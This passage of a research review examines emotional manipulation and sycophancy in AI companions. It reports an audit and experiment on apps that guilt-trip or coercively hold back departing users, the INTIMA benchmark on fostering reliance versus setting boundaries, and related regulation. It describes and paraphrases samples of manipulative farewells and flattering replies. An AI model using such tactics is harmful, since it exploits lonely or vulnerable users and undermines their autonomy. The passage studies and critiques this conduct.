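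The researchers audited six apps to find out how often they do this. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers coded whether the companion's reply used emotional pressure, such as guilt about leaving early or a hint that the user would miss something. On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies did, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

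A language model wrote the users' side of these conversations with real apps, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". On three of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, so the results partly depend on how those characters were written; a possessive vampire, for example, might cling to a departing user because the role calls for it. The audit shows what apps do by default after a very short acquaintance with the user, but not whether a company intended it.

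De Freitas and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,161 people to test whether the tactics work. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell and read one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
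| Claims to exist only for the user and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretends to grab her arm and forbids her to leave | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Wants to tell her one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the last reply, while anger led people to send more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing. Participants repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of these conversations and were polite about it in 43%. One reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough".

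The extra engagement resembles wanting without liking, but the effect was very small. Even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half to a paid session, and almost anyone would answer a partner who had one more thing to tell them. The experiment also does not show that such replies make people more attached. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, and needy or coercive language had the worst effects. A company that removed these tactics would lose some time per session but might keep more customers, and users would lose nothing they enjoyed.

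### A benchmark for boundaries

A model can also set boundaries, for example by telling users that it is software or suggesting that they talk to a friend. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a benchmark, *INTIMA*, to compare such replies with ones that encourage companionship. They drew themes such as loneliness, love and giving the AI a name from 53 detailed Reddit posts. Three language models turned these themes into 368 messages that a user might send. Another model, Qwen-3, then rated each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four of these encourage companionship (flattery, human-like emotion, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people), and the other four set boundaries.

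All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When users expressed love or friendship, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person and to point them towards other people. When users disclosed a vulnerability, such as depression, Claude set roughly as few boundaries as Gemma-3. OpenAI's o3-mini set more in those cases. The researchers conclude that boundaries weaken just when users need them most, but their results support this better for Claude than for o3-mini.

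INTIMA's scores are hard to interpret as evidence of harm. The benchmark counts follow-up questions as attempts to keep the user talking, but a question may be the kindest response to someone who has just mentioned a death. It scores only the first reply in each conversation and does not test whether users of higher-scoring models become more attached. A developer could improve a model's score by adding a line about professional help to every reply, which might irritate users without making them less attached.

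All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA to models' replies to simulated users who disclose personal matters, and replaces the single judge with a panel of three. The three judges each chose a different label in only about 1.57% of cases, well below the 22% that random labelling would produce, although agreement is easy to reach if most traits are rated low. A larger panel makes the scores more dependable but does not show what they mean for users.

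### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Reminders that a reply comes from an AI rest on the idea that people will give it less weight if they keep its source in mind. Cheng and colleagues tested part of this idea in their second experiment. They told some of the 801 participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although the text was the same. Participants who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and rated its quality lower. But sycophantic advice still made them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and the AI label did not significantly weaken either effect.

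The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, because detecting a difference between two effects takes more participants than detecting either effect alone. However, Cheng and colleagues cite Gallegos and colleagues, who similarly found that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. Both results concern a label on a message, which is a poor test of how repeated reminders affect a months-long relationship.

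Reminders could backfire. Participants who considered their adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its sycophancy, so a reminder that leads someone to think of the AI as an impartial machine might increase the influence it is meant to reduce. The experiment found no such effect on average. Reminders could also backfire through the double bind described by Brosnahan and Lipińska, in which an attached user takes the reminder as proof that her companion is not allowed to speak freely. That account is also theoretical, so backfiring is plausible but has not been directly demonstrated.

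The wording of a reminder that an AI is software may undermine the reminder. In one INTIMA example, a user says that the AI is the only one who truly understands her. Gemma-3 replies that it doesn't experience things as humans do, but also says that her words mean so much and brighten its day, "in a manner of speaking". Despite this clear disclosure, a lonely reader could easily feel closer to the model. A useful trial would assign users of a companion app to reminders with different wordings and frequencies, and measure their distress, how close they feel to the companion, and whether they know it is software.

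### Breaks, friction and user controls

Break prompts suggest that the user take a break during a long session. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025, but no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether they reduce attachment or dependence. They can only help if long sessions are the problem. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every night may never see one, and participants in the British trial became sad at losing an AI they had used for five to ten minutes a day. A badly timed prompt could also interrupt a user who has just begun describing a crisis.

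Deliberate friction, such as asking a student for an outline before drafting her essay, is meant to protect skills that users would otherwise stop practising. It could also give people time to reconsider, for example if an assistant suggested that an angry man wait an hour before sending the message it had written for him. Like break prompts, it seems to be untested as a way to limit dependence on an assistant. Users may dislike it, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated advice lower when it challenged them. Friction also affects everyone alike unless the assistant can tell who wants to learn and who only wants the task done.

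Personality settings let users choose a warmer or more businesslike manner. The people most drawn to a warm assistant may be the ones it affects most, so letting users choose may not be safer than choosing for them. No trial seems to have compared chosen styles with assigned ones. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, which is probably how many such settings work. The instructions reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than retraining did, but when users stated false beliefs, errors still rose by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in another. Developers could limit this loss of accuracy by testing every setting before offering it.

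Inspectable memory is meant to let users correct what an assistant has stored about them. A user can remove an old address, but she is unlikely to delete a mistaken belief that she still holds, or to notice that the notes leave out the assistant's objections. Changing how software writes the notes is therefore better supported by evidence than asking users to check them. Limiting memory would probably do little to prevent attachment, because the trials that switched it on and off found no detectable effect on closeness or separation distress. It would also remove much of what makes the assistant convenient.

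Companies can also warn users before they change or retire a model. Notice gives people time to save conversations, try the replacement and say goodbye. It seems worthwhile given the grief that followed past updates, but we can't tell from those updates how much notice helps. A company that moves users to a new model in stages could test this fairly easily by randomly varying how much warning each group receives. The main drawback of giving notice is that the old model stays in use longer, which matters if the company is replacing it because it misleads people.

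Encouraging human contact is the design choice most directly connected to users' welfare. In the Canadian trial, texting another student relieved loneliness but chatting with an AI did not, so an assistant that persuaded someone to text a friend could do good. But the trial itself arranged the human contact, and no published experiment appears to test whether an assistant's suggestion leads people to get in touch with anyone. INTIMA measures only whether a model makes the suggestion. Someone who has just explained that they have nobody to call may hear that suggestion as a rebuff.

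### Ratings today or outcomes next month

What a company measures largely determines which of these designs it ends up with. Developers usually compare two versions of an assistant and keep the one with the better result, and the experiments show how much the choice of measure can affect which version wins.

| What the developer measures | Version that wins | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after advice | Sycophantic | Users rated its advice 9–15% higher in quality |
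| Time in the app after a goodbye | The one that has one more thing to say | Users stayed 98 seconds instead of 16 |
| Wish to go on using the app | The one with a plain farewell | Emotional pressure made people more inclined to leave |
| Correct answers | The one without added warmth | Warmth training raised errors by 7.4 percentage points |
| Willingness to mend a quarrel | Critical | Users were readier to apologise or change their behaviour |

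Cheng and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone will reduce sycophancy, because users rate sycophantic answers more highly. Measuring outcomes over a longer period helps with some of these problems. A company that counted cancelled subscriptions instead of minutes would have a reason to drop needy farewells. But as the work on optimisation horizons showed, it would also give its assistant more time to raise its score by changing what users want. The measure has to include something the company does not earn money from, such as users' sleep, their contact with friends, or whether the student can now write her own essay.

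Such outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. A developer would need to assign versions at random, follow users for weeks and persuade them to answer questions about their lives, and the model may have been replaced by the time the results are in. A practical compromise would be to run occasional long trials and look for early signs that predict the later outcomes. Researchers could check, for instance, whether a high INTIMA score in the first conversation predicts separation distress in the fourth week.

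### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to avoid sycophancy. An October 2025 update added that the assistant should support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. These instructions largely overlap with INTIMA's boundary traits.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection and rejects reliance that they would not. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said that she wants to improve should get a different kind of help. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. This standard is more flexible than a general warning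 against reliance, but it shares a weakness with other standards based on endorsement, because the assistant may have changed what the user endorses.

Character.AI instead restricted access, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. If enforced, this protects teenagers more reliably than a change of tone because it removes the exposure. It also takes the service away from teenagers who benefited from it and does not change how characters talk to adults.

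OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents set standards for a model's replies but no targets for how users should be doing after a month. A company could therefore follow its own rules and still not know whether they work.

### What the law requires

California was among the first places to regulate companion chatbots. Its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its entry into force to 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) summarises the main duties of operators, who must notify users that they are dealing with an AI, maintain protocols to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Reporting starts on 1 July 2027. Operators must give the notice only where a reasonable person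 could otherwise take the chatbot for a human, but they must always give it to minors and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

The law also lets injured people sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could expose companies to significant damages claims. That risk may give them more reason to comply than the duties alone would.

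New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. It prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 1701 — Prohibitions and requirements* (2026). Users of any age must also see a notice that they are talking to an AI. The notices appear at the start of each session and every three hours, according to the Rockland County Business Journal.

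China's rules on human-like interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 focused more on dependence than either American law does. It called for a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use, barred providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave, and prohibited dependence as a design goal.

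| Duty | Where it appears | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | California, New York, China's draft | A label lowered trust but did not detectably weaken sycophantic advice |
| Remind them, or suggest a break, after two or three hours | New York; California for minors; China's draft | Apparently untested; attachment can form in much shorter daily sessions |
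| Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | California, New York | In the logs of people who reported harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or offered help in just over half of cases |
| Report crisis referrals each year | California | Would produce new data on crises, though not on attachment |
| Let users leave without obstruction | China's draft | Emotional farewells kept people in the app without adding to their enjoyment |

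The duty on self-harm addresses a failure that researchers have documented, but it is still unknown whether the required protocols reduce it. The ban on obstructing exits matches the experimental evidence most closely. The three-hour reminders have the weakest support, but they impose little burden, and a notice at the start of every session will reach people who never chat for three hours.

Neither American law covers sycophancy, warmth or the sudden replacement of a model, even though the evidence that design affects users is strongest for the first two. A rule against sycophancy would be hard to write because it would have to distinguish deserved support from flattery. New York's law defines a companion partly by whether it retains information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones. Memory is a convenient way to identify such products, but in the trials it contributed much less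 to attachment than warmth did.

Both laws target systems that sustain a human-like relationship, and their wording makes it arguable whether they cover general-purpose assistants. That matters because far more people seek companionship from products such as ChatGPT than from dedicated companion apps. A further bill, in the New York State Senate, would prohibit companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, which would regulate their design instead of requiring notices.

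Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release, including tests for sycophancy. These audits could be quick, since the questions and scoring methods already exist. They would detect a model that flatters everyone in its first reply, but would miss one whose influence builds up over months of use.
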